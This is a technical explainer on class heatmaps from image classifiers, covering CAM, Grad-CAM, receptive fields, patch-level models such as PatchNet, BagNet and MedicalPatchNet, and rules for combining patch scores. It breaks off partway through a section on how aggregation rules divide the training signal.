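# Class heatmaps from patch-level image classification: how they are built, how sharp they are, and how to check them

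## Background: image classifiers, receptive fields and class heatmaps

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "benign" and "malignant" for photographs of skin lesions. A class heatmap uses brightness or colour to show how much each part of the picture counted for one of those classes and, in some versions, against it. People use heatmaps to check whether a classifier relied on the lesion or on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the disease.

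Most heatmaps come from networks that process the whole image at once, with a separate procedure computing the map afterwards. A smaller group of classifiers scores small square regions of the image, called patches, one by one and combines the scores into a decision. The heatmap then shows each patch's score at that patch's position in the image. Classifiers are built this way because of how ordinary image networks handle position.

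### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional neural network processes an image with small tables of weights called kernels, often 3 by 3 in size. It lays a kernel over a block of pixels, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the result into a new grid. Then it shifts the kernel and repeats the calculation. This operation, called convolution, uses the same weights at every position, so a kernel that responds to a dark edge responds to it anywhere in the image.

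Each layer has many kernels, and each kernel produces its own grid, called a channel. Between layers the network applies a function, usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each kernel in the next layer takes all of these channels as input, so later channels can respond to textures and parts of objects.

The grids shrink as the image passes through the network. A layer may shift the kernel by two positions instead of one (a stride of two), or it may pool, keeping only the largest or the average value in each 2 by 2 block. Either step halves the width and height, so five such steps turn a 224 by 224 pixel image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with one number per channel in each cell.

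From this last grid the network computes a logit for every class: a score that can be any positive or negative number. Softmax turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2 and 0 into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. For a yes-or-no question with a single score $s$, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-s})$ also turns a logit of 2 into 0.88. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the logit for "dog" fell. This is a good reason to draw heatmaps from logits, as the two methods below do.

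### How much of the image a cell depends on

The receptive field of a cell is the region of the input image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width $r$ for a plain stack of layers, where layer $l$ has kernel size $k_l$ and stride $s_l$:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

Adding layers widens the receptive field, and subsampling multiplies the width that later layers add. Four layers of 3 by 3 kernels with stride one have a receptive field 9 pixels wide. Inserting a 2 by 2 pooling step with stride two after the second layer increases the width to 14 pixels, because the pooling step adds 1 pixel and each later layer adds 4 instead of 2.

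Receptive fields get very large in full-sized networks. Araujo and his co-authors computed a width of 212 pixels for VGG-16, a plain stack of layers from 2014, and 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a deeper design from 2015. ResNet-152 reaches 1,507 pixels. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so a cell in the last grid of a ResNet can depend on every pixel of the input.

Some pixels in a cell's receptive field influence it more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence as how much a cell changes when one input pixel changes slightly. Influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly as a bell curve, because pixels near the centre have many more paths to the cell than pixels at the edge. For $n$ layers of equal weights, the width of that curve grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, while the full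 field grows with $n$. By their formula, twenty layers of 3 by 3 kernels have a field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the influence is under 4 pixels.

Training widens the curve. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels across, and the part with noticeable influence grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels across during training. That is still about two thirds of the width of a 224-pixel image.

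### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that a network trained only on image labels can also indicate where the class is, provided that its last steps are simple enough. Their method, class activation mapping or CAM, needs a network that ends in a particular way. Call the value of channel $k$ at cell $(x,y)$ of the last grid $f_k(x,y)$. The network averages each channel over all $Z$ cells, a step called global average pooling, and so keeps one number per channel. A linear classifier multiplies these averages by weights $w_k^c$, one for each pair of channel and class, and adds them up. The sums can change places:

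$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)}_{M_c(x,y)}$$

The inner sum $M_c(x,y)$ is the class activation map. It takes the same weights that the classifier uses on the averages and applies them at each cell separately. A made-up grid of four cells with two channels, with weights 1.5 and −0.5 for some class, shows the arithmetic:

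| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Map value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The logit is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is also the mean of the map. The two are equal because Zhou and colleagues set the classifier's constant term to zero, so the map accounts for the whole logit. The map contains evidence both for and against the class. They enlarged it to the size of the image for display.

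Few networks of the time ended this way, so Zhou and colleagues modified several. They removed the final layers, added a convolution with 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a linear classifier, and trained the result further on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The changes reduced accuracy somewhat. For VGG, the share of images whose top-ranked class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%.

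### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild. Their procedure is a post hoc method: it computes a heatmap for a finished network that nobody designed to supply one. Many networks have several layers between the last grid and the logit, so there is no single weight per channel to read off. Grad-CAM estimates one from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the logit $y^c$ changes when a value in the grid changes slightly, and the network can compute all of them in one backward pass. Averaging over the cells gives each channel $A^k$ a weight, and the map is the weighted sum with its negative values set to zero:

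$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear classifier, these weights equal the CAM weights up to a constant factor. In other networks they are a linear approximation to the later layers, and the map need no longer add up to the logit. The ReLU also discards evidence against the class. When Selvaraju and colleagues removed it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well.

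Grad-CAM and CAM located objects about equally well in ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. The top guess had the wrong class or a badly placed box in 56.5% of images with Grad-CAM and 57.2% with CAM. Grad-CAM's advantage was that it required no changes to the classifier.

### Why the maps blur

When a classifier reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid, the heatmap has only 49 values for 50,176 pixels, and the centres of neighbouring cells lie 32 pixels apart. To enlarge the map to the size of the image, software fills in the pixels between the centres by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest cells. If one interior cell has a high value and all others are zero, the enlarged map shows a smooth hill 64 pixels wide at its base, which covers about a twelfth of the image. Spots 10 and 30 pixels across in the original image can produce the same hill.

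A finer grid makes the heatmap sharper. With 14 by 14 cells, the centres are 16 pixels apart and the hill is half as wide. Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network with a 7 by 7 grid, with their rebuilt version, which has a 14 by 14 grid. They counted an image as correct if any of the top five guesses had the right class and a good box. The error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the rebuilt network was the worse classifier. They attributed the improvement to the finer grid. The two networks also differ in their final layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grid size, but the direction of the change matches what the geometry predicts.

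Besides interpolation, the size of the receptive field limits how precisely a heatmap can locate evidence. A cell occupies 32 pixels on the map, but its value may come from evidence well outside them. In ResNet-50 its receptive field is 483 pixels wide, and even an effective width of 150 pixels would span almost five cells. Better interpolation could make a peak look sharper, but it would not show where within those 150 pixels the evidence lay.

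Researchers have worked on such maps for another ten years. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that introduce, refine or analyse these methods, and lists low spatial resolution among the recurring gaps of the gradient-based ones. Some newer methods, such as LayerCAM, add maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids; others train an extra network to draw the map at full size. Eshghi and colleagues warn that higher resolution can amplify noise, and that a map can look sharp without being faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model's output depends on. They found no weighting rule that guarantees faithfulness and high resolution with little computation for every kind of model, and no common standard for evaluating the maps. Researchers have also extended the approach to vision transformers, networks that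 pass information between image patches from the first layers on.

Another weakness is that the maps may not distinguish between classes. Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as class-specific, with an example where the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog. *CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods produce nearly identical maps for different classes. Both results can be true, since a cat and a dog occupy different parts of the image, while two similar species of bird share most of their features and activate the same channels. The maps remain popular despite this weakness because they are quick to compute. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) credits gradient and activation methods with solving the speed problem, which makes them useful for quick inspection and debugging.

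### Three complaints from 2017

All of these methods leave the classifier's view of the image unchanged. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such post hoc explanation from self-interpretable models, which are designed so that the recognition process itself can be inspected. *PatchNet* (Radhakrishnan, Uhler and colleagues, 2017) argued for a self-interpretable model, with medical images in mind, and gave three reasons for not relying on CAM and Grad-CAM.

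**Lost spatial correspondence.** They wrote that there is no mathematical guarantee that the last grid keeps the spatial relationships of the image after max pooling. A network that pools down to a single cell has lost them. They cite Luo and colleagues for the general point, but those results lean the other way. Luo and colleagues suggest that the grids may retain position, because influence concentrates at the centre of the receptive field. Neither paper establishes whether an ordinary classifier retains position. The only trained classifier that Luo and colleagues measured had no pooling, and their street-scene network learned from labels for each pixel, which encourages it to keep track of position. How far evidence shifts from its original position in a given network therefore has to be measured.

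**Blur from enlargement** follows from the arithmetic above, but its amount depends on the network. The CAM network that Radhakrishnan and colleagues built for comparison had only three pooling layers, so their skin images of 192 by 256 pixels give a grid of 24 by 32 cells with centres 8 pixels apart. Enlargement alone should therefore blur its heatmaps much less than those from the standard 7 by 7 grid.

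A network with access to the whole image can classify it correctly from a single telltale feature, so training does not push it to find the others, even though a doctor would want to see them all. Radhakrishnan and colleagues considered this the most important complaint.

Zhou and colleagues had claimed nearly the opposite for CAM. They reasoned that global average pooling should push the network to identify the object's full extent, because the average is highest when every cell that contains part of the object responds, whereas the maximum depends only on the highest-scoring cell. When they trained GoogLeNet both ways, averaging located objects only slightly better, with 43.0% error against 45.3% for the maximum by the five-guess measure. Their reasoning also holds only if each cell's score depends on a different part of the image. If every cell's receptive field covers the whole image,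 many cells can respond to the same feature, and the average can be high even though the network has detected only that feature.

Patch scoring cuts the image into small regions before classification, gives the network each region separately, and averages the results. This resembles CAM, where the logit is also a mean of local scores. But a CAM cell can draw on most of the picture, while a patch score depends only on the patch because the network receives nothing else. The network therefore also lacks any surrounding context it might need to classify the patch correctly. In an earlier, related method mentioned by Selvaraju and colleagues, Oquab and colleagues classified many patches containing a given pixel and averaged the scores to obtain a value for that pixel.

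## Patch evidence: scoring small regions for a class

A patch classifier applies the same function to every patch of the image. If $x_i$ is patch number $i$ and $f_c$ is the network's output for class $c$, the patch score is

$$s_i^c = f_c(x_i)$$

The position of the patch is not part of the input, so two identical patches get the same score wherever they lie.

### What the score measures

Only whole images are labeled, for example as "melanoma", and the loss (the error that training reduces) compares this label with the image's score. When a melanoma image scores too low, training raises the scores of its patches. Patches of ordinary skin also occur in benign images, and training on those images lowers the patches' scores again. Patches with a texture that occurs mostly in melanomas keep their high scores because training on benign images rarely lowers them.

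A patch score measures how well the patch's content predicts the image's label, whether or not the patch shows the thing the label names. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced a patch classifier called BagNet and looked up the highest-scoring patches for each class. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Photographs of tench typically show someone holding up the catch, so fingers are good evidence for the label "tench", even though a person would label the patch itself "hand".

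Some designs assign the image's label to every patch during training. Côté (2026), in *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images*, trained networks to recognise 20 tree species from photographs of trunks, and added a loss term that treats the species as the correct label for every patch. This is reasonable for bark because nearly every patch shows the species. In an X-ray with one small nodule, the same term would train the network to classify dozens of patches of healthy lung as diseased.

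Patch scores are easy to confuse with attention weights, which many patch-based models also compute. Côté's network turns each patch into a vector $h_i$, computes a weight $\alpha_i$ for it, and classifies the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$. The weights are positive and add up to one. Each patch has a single weight regardless of the number of classes, so the weight does not indicate which class the patch supports. A heavily weighted patch may count against the predicted class. Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens (2025), in *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, make the same objection to attention maps from vision transformers. In Côté's experiments, the weights carried little information at all. With patches 512 pixels wide they were almost equal, and with 224-pixel patches the heavier ones formed no pattern that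 a person could relate to features of the bark.

A different kind of patch value comes from applying an ordinary vision transformer's classifier to its individual patch vectors. The transformer bases its decision on one additional vector, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) proves that a map of these patch values can be arbitrary. The proof varies a constant $\alpha$ that has no effect on the class-token logits, so the decisions stay the same. The patch logits are on average higher on the object than on the background for any positive $\alpha$ and lower for $\alpha \leq -1$, and they all approach the same value as $|\alpha|$ grows. When a model computes its decision from the patch scores alone, the map cannot vary this freely, because changing it would generally change the decision.

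### Three ways to confine a score to a patch

**PatchNet**, by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, cuts the image into patches and passes each one through the same small network. The network has seven convolutional layers, each with 64 kernels of 3 by 3, and no pooling. Padding keeps the grids at full size, so a 21 by 21 patch produces 64 grids of 21 by 21 values. After the seventh layer, each value depends on at most 15 by 15 pixels. The network then combines information from the whole patch by computing a weighted sum of each grid, with a learned weight for every position. A tanh function maps the 64 sums to the range from −1 to 1, a linear layer combines them, and a sigmoid turns the result into a probability for one of the model's two classes.

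Radhakrishnan and colleagues avoided standard networks because these rely on pooling, which they considered unnecessary on such small inputs. They also trained from random starting weights, since pretrained weights might suit features of a different scale. The design needs so much memory that only four images fitted into a training batch, against 64 for the comparison networks.

**BagNet** scores small regions without cutting the image into patches. Brendel and Bethge took ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 kernels with 1 by 1 kernels, which combine the channels at one position and do not widen the receptive field. With five 3 by 3 convolutions, and a stride of two in the second, third and fourth, the receptive field grows from 3 to 5, 9, 17 and 33 pixels. Brendel and Bethge built versions with receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

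Each cell of BagNet's last grid holds 2,048 channel values computed from one patch, and a linear classifier turns them into a logit for every class, as in class activation mapping. Neighbouring patches overlap and share most of their computation, so one pass through the network scores them all. BagNet is still slower than the network it is based on (about 155 images per second against 570) because it shrinks its grids less and has more positions to process.

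**MedicalPatchNet** (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) returns to cutting the image into separate tiles, but uses a standard network pretrained on ImageNet. Wienholt and colleagues scaled chest X-rays to 512 by 512 pixels and divided each into 64 non-overlapping tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. For each tile, an EfficientNetV2-S, which is a convolutional network, computes 14 logits, one for each label in the CheXpert collection. The labels include pneumonia, fracture and "no finding". Wienholt and colleagues changed only the network's first layer, to accept grey images, and its last layer. They trained it on 223,414 X-rays labelled by an automatic tool, and computed the loss only for the whole image. Training took about four hours.

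The comparison model was also an EfficientNetV2-S, trained on the same data with the same procedure, but it took the whole X-ray as input. This comparison is better controlled than PatchNet's, where the patch model and the models it is compared with are different networks.

Patch widths in pixels mean little across these models, because the images differ in size. The share of the image that one patch covers is easier to compare:

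| Model and images | Image size | Patch width | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchNet, cell nuclei | 128 × 128 | 11, 17 or 31 | 0.7, 1.8 or 5.9% |
| PatchNet, skin lesions | 192 × 256 | 21 | 0.9% |
| BagNet, photographs | 224 × 224 | 9, 17 or 33 | 0.2, 0.6 or 2.2% |
| MedicalPatchNet, chest X-rays | 512 × 512 | 64 | 1.6% |

### How much accuracy small patches cost

Patch size is the main choice in all three designs. A patch as large as the image makes the model an ordinary classifier. Smaller patches locate the evidence more precisely but give the network less information, and how much accuracy drops depends on the task.

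**Cell nuclei.** Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained PatchNet at three patch sizes to tell normal cell nuclei from fibrocystic ones, which represent a benign or pre-malignant state. In the table, CAM is their class activation mapping network and VGG-11 is an ordinary classifier.

| Model | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Validation loss | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchNet, 11 pixels | 92.7% | 80.8% | 0.553 | 213 |
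| PatchNet, 17 pixels | 92.6% | 81.8% | 0.504 | 132 |
| PatchNet, 31 pixels | 95.4% | 83.2% | 0.416 | 79 |
| CAM | 85.9% | 82.1% | 0.456 | 14 |
| VGG-11 | 95.8% | 90.5% | 0.242 | 42 |

The validation set had 380 images, so the rise in accuracy from 80.8% to 83.2% amounts to nine nuclei and could be chance. The steady fall in the loss is better evidence that larger patches helped. VGG-11's lead of 7.3 points is about 28 nuclei and much less likely to be chance. Missing context may not explain all of that lead. PatchNet with 31-pixel patches fitted the training images almost as well as VGG-11 did, but its performance dropped far more on new images, which suggests that it overfitted.

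**Textures.** The order reversed on photographs of cracked and perforated surfaces. PatchNet with 31-pixel patches classified 90.0% of the validation images correctly, compared with 78.8% for CAM and 75.0% for VGG-11. All the networks started from random weights and trained on only 160 images. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the result to cracks and holes recurring across each image, which gives a patch network many training examples per image and a whole-image network only one. They expect a smaller advantage where the features that identify the class do not fill the image. VGG-11 is also a weak baseline with so little data, and starting it from ImageNet weights might have narrowed the gap.

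The skin lesion results are weak evidence of accuracy. With 21-pixel patches, PatchNet reached 75.3% on the test images, against 74.2% for VGG-11 and 60.4% for CAM. All three scored below the 80.5% that comes from answering "benign" every time, since 483 of the 600 test images are benign. The losses have the same problem. Giving every image a 19.5% chance of melanoma, the actual share in the test set, would yield a loss of 0.493, lower than PatchNet's 0.519.

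PatchNet may still have learned something. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained on equal numbers of benign and malignant images to keep the networks from always predicting "benign", and a network trained that way will label too many benign lesions malignant on a test set with few melanomas. Judging it requires the share of melanomas and the share of benign lesions it classified correctly, or a measure that does not depend on the mix of classes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report neither for the classification.

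BagNet provided the first large-scale evidence from everyday photographs. The usual ImageNet score counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's top five. BagNet scored 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, the whole-image network of 2012, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. The larger patches each cover 2% of the image, and BagNet averages the evidence from them without any information about how they fit together. VGG-16, which receives the whole image, scored 90.1% in Brendel and Bethge's tests, 2.5 points higher than BagNet with the larger patches.

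Part of the explanation is that classifying ImageNet photographs requires little knowledge of how their parts are arranged. Brendel and Bethge altered the photographs with a texture synthesis method that keeps local patterns but scrambles their layout. People find many of these images hard to recognise, yet VGG-16 still scored 79.4% on them. The texture synthesis method does not work for ResNets, and Brendel and Bethge found stronger interactions between distant image parts in deeper networks, so the result may not hold for such networks.

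Photographs with several objects are harder for patch models. Wienholt and colleagues also trained MedicalPatchNet on PASCAL VOC, where each image can carry several labels. They compared the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the label scores higher than one without it (guessing gives 0.5). After 30 rounds of training, the patch model reached 0.959 and the whole-image model 0.974. They call this gap slightly larger than the one on X-rays, but it looks serious on other measures. At practically the same rate of false alarms, the patch model found 64% of the labelled objects and the whole-image model 81%.

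Cutting chest X-rays into tiles lowered the average AUROC very little. On ten findings, it was 0.907 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.908 for the whole-image model. On all 14 labels, it was 0.902 and 0.911, so the other four averaged about 0.89 and 0.92, respectively. Wienholt and colleagues name pneumonia as the exception. Its AUROC was 0.815 with 64-pixel tiles and 0.906 with 256-pixel tiles.

Detecting pneumonia may well require a wider view, but only about 14 of the 668 test X-rays carry the label, so a few images could account for much of the difference. Averaged over all labels, the AUROC stayed between about 0.900 and 0.911 for patches of 64, 128, 256 and 512 pixels. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, it was between 0.966 and 0.971. When Wienholt and colleagues repeated the main comparison with another network, ConvNeXt-Base, the average AUROC over all 14 labels was 0.898 with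 patches and 0.899 without.

In retinal images, lesion size appears to affect how well a BagNet compares with a ResNet-50. Djoumessi and colleagues trained both on retinal photographs 512 pixels wide, using 33-pixel patches for the BagNet. In grading diabetic retinopathy, whose early signs are tiny bulges and bleeds in the vessels, BagNet was correct in 85.9% of images and ResNet-50 in 85.7%. In grading macular degeneration, where the lesions are larger, BagNet reached 74.5% and ResNet-50 78.2%. Always answering "no retinopathy" would give about 73% accuracy on the retinopathy task, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also puts BagNet level or slightly ahead on retinopathy (0.826 against 0.815) and behind on macular degeneration (0.882 against 0.899).

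*This actually looks like that* (2024) reports a similar result for drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina. Its model, which uses a BagNet with 33-pixel patches, detected them in cross-sectional scans about as well as whole-image networks did.

**Bark** gives the most detailed recent curve. Côté varied the patch width in five steps, with these results at the two ends and for the whole photograph:

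| Input | Accuracy of a single input | Accuracy for the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 160-pixel patches | 75.2% | about 88% |
| 512-pixel patches | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| Whole photograph | 91.9% | 91.9% |

Accuracy rose with each increase in patch size, though the last increase, from 384 to 512 pixels, raised the accuracy for the photograph by only 0.2 points. The whole photograph is the best single input, but combining 512-pixel patches is more accurate. Côté attributes this to two things. A whole image leaves nothing to average, and the network received it shrunk to 224 pixels, which blurs the fine texture of the bark. The second reason concerns resolution, not context, so the result does not show that a patch model would be more accurate than a whole-image model that received the full-size photograph.

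Larger patches also mean fewer patches per photograph, on average 38 at 512 pixels compared with 347 at 160. To separate the two effects, Côté kept the patches at 224 pixels and varied their number. Accuracy was 88.8% with four patches, 91.3% with 64 and 91.5% with 256. The number therefore hardly matters beyond a few dozen, and the gain from larger patches comes from what each one contains.

These differences can disappear when images of the same subject appear in both the training and test sets. The bark collection has about 23 photographs of each tree, and Côté's figures come from tests on trees that were absent from training. When photographs of the same tree could appear in both sets, the whole-image model's score rose to 99.2% and the patch model's to 99.9%, and the ways of combining patches no longer differed. Medical collections with several images per patient carry the same risk,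 which Djoumessi and colleagues avoided by keeping each participant's images in the same set.

### Choosing size and overlap by search

Radhakrishnan and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the subject to choose a patch size that matches the scale of the features. In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the size, testing six widths from 48 to 112 pixels and five degrees of overlap, with strides from 0.25 to 0.80 of the patch width. Their model passes each patch through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50, matches the result to a set of recurring visual patterns, and uses a second network to combine the patterns into a decision. This second network mixes information from different patches, so its output is not a sum of patch scores, but the search still shows how the choice of patches affects accuracy.

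Three of the datasets contain skin lesions, and the fourth contains ImageNet photographs of ambulances and recreational vehicles. Hossain and colleagues report these AUROC values for a selection of settings:

| Patch width and stride ratio | HAM10000 (skin) | PH2 (skin) | Derm7pt (skin) | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels, 0.50 | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.835 | 0.972 |
| 70 pixels, 0.50 | 0.928 | 0.910 | 0.863 | 0.984 |
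| 96 pixels, 0.65 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.848 | 0.991 |
| 112 pixels, 0.50 | 0.924 | 0.910 | 0.845 | 0.989 |
| Whole image, ResNet-50 | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.828 | 0.980 |

The best patch width depends on the dataset. The smallest patches did best on two of the skin collections, while patches twice as wide did best on the vehicle images. Hossain and colleagues chose 70 pixels with a stride of half the width, because it beat the whole-image network on AUROC, accuracy and F1 (which balances missed cases against false alarms) in three of the four datasets.

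The differences are small, and PH2 has only 200 images, about 30 of them used for testing. The reported values also come from the test images, so if they were used to choose the setting, they overstate its performance. Apart from any effect on accuracy, overlap makes it less likely that a structure is split between patches and appears whole in none of them. Hossain and colleagues say that overlap only partly solves this problem.

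### Tasks that need a wider view

Wienholt and colleagues give pulmonary congestion as an example of what their model cannot capture. The condition often appears as an enlarged heart together with infiltrates (areas of abnormal density) in both lungs. No single 64-pixel tile contains all of these signs, and the model processes each tile independently before the averaging.

The total of the patch scores reflects how much evidence an image contains, but not how that evidence is arranged. Suppose an enlarged heart adds 2 to the total and each infiltrate adds 1. A patient with an enlarged heart and one infiltrate in each lung then scores 4, as does a patient with a normal heart and four infiltrates. Training could reduce this confusion by giving the heart a much larger value. But two infiltrates in the same lung would still count as much as one in each, unless the patches themselves show which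 side they come from.

Brendel and Bethge make the same point with a bicycle. For a model of this kind, a picture of five unconnected wheels carries more evidence for the class "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because the model ignores whether the picture also shows a frame and a saddle.

Shape is similarly lost when patches are much smaller than the object. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that the network can then learn only the area of a structure. Patches from inside a uniform spot all look alike, so a large spot differs from a small one only in how many of these patches it contains.

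A small patch can also be ambiguous on its own. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet often used typewriter keys as evidence for a handheld computer and text on T-shirts as evidence for a book jacket. In one photograph of a cleaver, the edges of sliced green cucumber looked like an apple, and the model predicted "Granny Smith". A wider view would include the blade, but VGG-16 had that view and also misclassified the image.

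It is hard to tell from a task's definition whether it needs a wide view. Doctors judge an enlarged heart by its width relative to the chest, and a tile one eighth as wide as the X-ray cannot contain both sides of the heart. Yet Wienholt and colleagues report that their model matched the whole-image network on enlarged hearts and every other finding except pneumonia. Local signs, perhaps the look of the heart's border, must predict the label well enough in this collection. A shortcut could also predict the label well, and accuracy alone would not reveal it.

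Brendel and Bethge propose using patch models to measure how well features of a given size can solve a task. Training BagNets with several patch sizes gives a lower bound for each size, since a better network might get more out of the same patches. If a BagNet is nearly as accurate as a whole-image model, local evidence is enough for that dataset. A large gap in accuracy is harder to interpret because weak training could also cause it, as PatchNet's results on cell nuclei illustrate.

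Digital pathology slides are so large that models always process them in patches. *BagShift* (2026) measured how results change when a model receives only some of a slide's patches, and suggests that the effect depends on how local the evidence is. The grade of a prostate cancer depends on the two main growth patterns in the tissue, so a selection from one area can miss one of them. A metastasis in a lymph node may be a single small spot, which a selection can miss entirely. Results for distinguishing two types of lung cancer worsened less. The comparison across tasks is loose, as *BagShift* acknowledges, because 128 patches were a quarter of the maximum for the prostate and lung slides but only about 2.5% of a typical lymph node slide.

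A model can regain context by combining information across patches before it scores them. Djoumessi and colleagues added a self-attention layer between BagNet and its classifier. In this layer, each cell of the grid draws on other cells in the same window. Accuracy on macular degeneration rose from 74.5% to 76.8%, closing more than half of the gap to ResNet-50, but accuracy on diabetic retinopathy hardly changed. The model still averages a map of class evidence, but each value now depends on pixels outside its own 33-pixel patch.

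## Combining patch scores into a decision on the image

An aggregation rule combines the patch scores for a class into one score for the image. Most of the patch models described so far use a fixed formula with no learned parameters. The formula affects the heatmap as well as the decision, because it determines how the gradient is divided among the patches during training, and so which patches end up bright.

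Below, $s_i$ is the logit of patch $i$ for one class, $q_i = \sigma(s_i)$ is the patch's probability after the sigmoid, $n$ is the number of patches, and $P$ is the image's probability for the class.

### Five fixed rules

PatchNet averages probabilities:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i$$

BagNet and MedicalPatchNet average the logits first and convert the result afterwards:

$$P = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\Big)$$

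BagNet, which chooses among a thousand classes, uses softmax instead of the sigmoid. Wienholt and colleagues convert scores to probabilities last to avoid limiting any patch's influence on the result. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if their model averaged probabilities, each of its 64 patches could contribute at most 1/64 to the image's score.

Either average suits a property that shows all over the image, such as bark, better than a disease that shows in one spot. Multiple instance learning, the branch of machine learning that trains on labelled groups of unlabelled items, has a standard assumption for the single spot. As *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) states it, a group is positive if at least one of its items is positive. The maximum applies this directly:

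$$P = \max_i q_i$$

Log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. *From Image-level to Pixel-level Labeling with Convolutional Networks* (2014) used it to learn labels for single pixels from labels for whole images:

$$P = \sigma(S), \qquad S = \frac{1}{r}\log\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{r s_i}\Big]$$

The constant $r$ sets how much the high logits dominate $S$, which approaches the largest logit as $r$ grows and the mean logit as $r$ shrinks towards zero.

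Noisy-or treats every patch as a separate chance of a positive finding, so the image is negative only if all of its patches are:

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - q_i)$$

The rules give very different results on simple inputs, such as an image of 16 patches in which one patch has a logit of +8 and the other fifteen have −1. The table also gives the results when the highest logit is raised to +20 and when all 16 logits are −1.

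| Rule | One patch at +8 | One patch at +20 | All patches at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Mean of logits | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Maximum | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.27 |
| Log-sum-exp, $r=1$ | 0.995 | above 0.999 | 0.27 |
| Noisy-or | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.993 |

When one patch scores +8, both averages give a negative decision and the other three rules give a positive one. The averages therefore miss the tumour if that patch shows one, but the maximum gives a false positive if the patch shows a hair or scratch that resembles a tumour, whatever the other fifteen patches score.

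Raising the strong patch's logit from +8 to +20 changes the decision under the mean of logits, which counts the increase in full. The patch's probability was already 0.9997, so the mean of probabilities rises by only 0.00002. Log-sum-exp can fall anywhere between the mean and the maximum. In the first image, it gives 0.47 for $r = 0.1$ and 0.94 for $r = 0.5$.

Noisy-or returns 0.993 for an image in which all 16 patches score −1, which counts against the class. Each patch still has a probability of 0.27, and 16 independent chances of 27% would almost certainly produce at least one hit. But patches of the same skin are not independent. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions* calls noisy-or the more principled rule in general but questions its merits for sound recordings, where neighbouring moments resemble each other. With 64 tiles, the average tile of a negative image must have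 a probability of about 1% or lower for noisy-or to keep the image below 0.5. Noisy-or also requires a long product, and *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) notes that multiplying many small numbers leads to underflow, where the result rounds to zero. At a probability of 0.27 per patch, this happens after about 330 patches in 32-bit arithmetic.

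Audio researchers have tried other compromises. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) includes a weighted mean that uses each probability as its own weight, so high scores count for more. This mean gives 0.41 for the first image above. Other models learn the weights with an attention layer.

### How each rule divides the training signal

For an image that does belong to the class, the loss is $-\log P$. The training signal for patch $i$ is the rate at which this loss falls as the patch's logit rises:

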